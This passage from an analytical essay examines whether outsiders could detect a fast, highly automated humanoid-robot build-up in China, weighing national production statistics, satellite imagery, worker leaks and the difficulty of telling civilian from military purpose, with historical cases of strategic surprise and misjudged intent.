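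The slow first doubling that Binder describes would also give observers more time. If electricity generation takes about four years to double, outsiders who miss the first year of construction still have three years to see the rest. They could tell that something large was happening from national totals for power, steel or cement, without finding every plant.

This argument is weakest early in a build-up. A robot industry that makes 100,000 units a year would use a tiny share of China's electricity and steel, and even after several doublings its use would be lost in normal fluctuations. Someone relying on national totals would notice the build-up only once it was a large part of the economy. China also publishes those totals and could delay or alter them, although outsiders can check some of them with satellite images, for example by counting the cooling towers in use.

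Automation would also remove most of the people who might reveal a build-up. Much of what outsiders know about Alabuga and Natanz came from leaked documents, recruiters' promises and dissidents, but a fully automated factory would have almost no workers to talk. UBTECH already uses its own robots to load and move goods at Liuzhou. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff today. A workforce that large is unlikely to keep a secret for long, though a few hundred engineers might.

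### Why purpose might be easy to hide

A state may not need to hide its factories if it can give them an innocent explanation. China already makes robots in the open. NDTV reports that the country produced 635,056 industrial robots from January to July 2026, 28.5% more than a year earlier. UBTECH publicized the Liuzhou plant, and a satellite image of it would show what the company had announced. The roof would look the same in that image if the government ordered the plant to make military robots instead.

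Past surprises support this view. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, describes misleading rivals about one's intentions as the easiest way to surprise them. Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as military exercises. Before the 1968 Tet Offensive, American analysts saw enemy forces build up but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. American policymakers were shocked when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in 2025, although its progress had been visible in published papers and patents.

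Suspicion can also mislead. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, partly because it had deceived inspectors before, but invading forces found none. A government that treated every new robot factory as a weapons plant would repeatedly make the same mistake, and might start the arms race it feared.

The purpose of munitions is hard to hide for long because soldiers have to store, test and fire them. Robots are different because the same machine can work in a warehouse, a shell factory or a robot factory, and new software can change its purpose. A rival that saw a robot industry double every year would have good reason to worry even if every robot did civilian work, since military strength would depend on how quickly the owner could switch to military production. Binder similarly writes that military power still rests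 on industrial capacity.

So for robots, the more important question is how much is being built and where, which is also what satellites show best. But knowing the scale alone does little to help a rival decide how to respond. The rival could justify matching an openly civilian build-up as ordinary industrial policy, whereas sanctions or an ultimatum would require evidence of intent, which images of factories don't provide.
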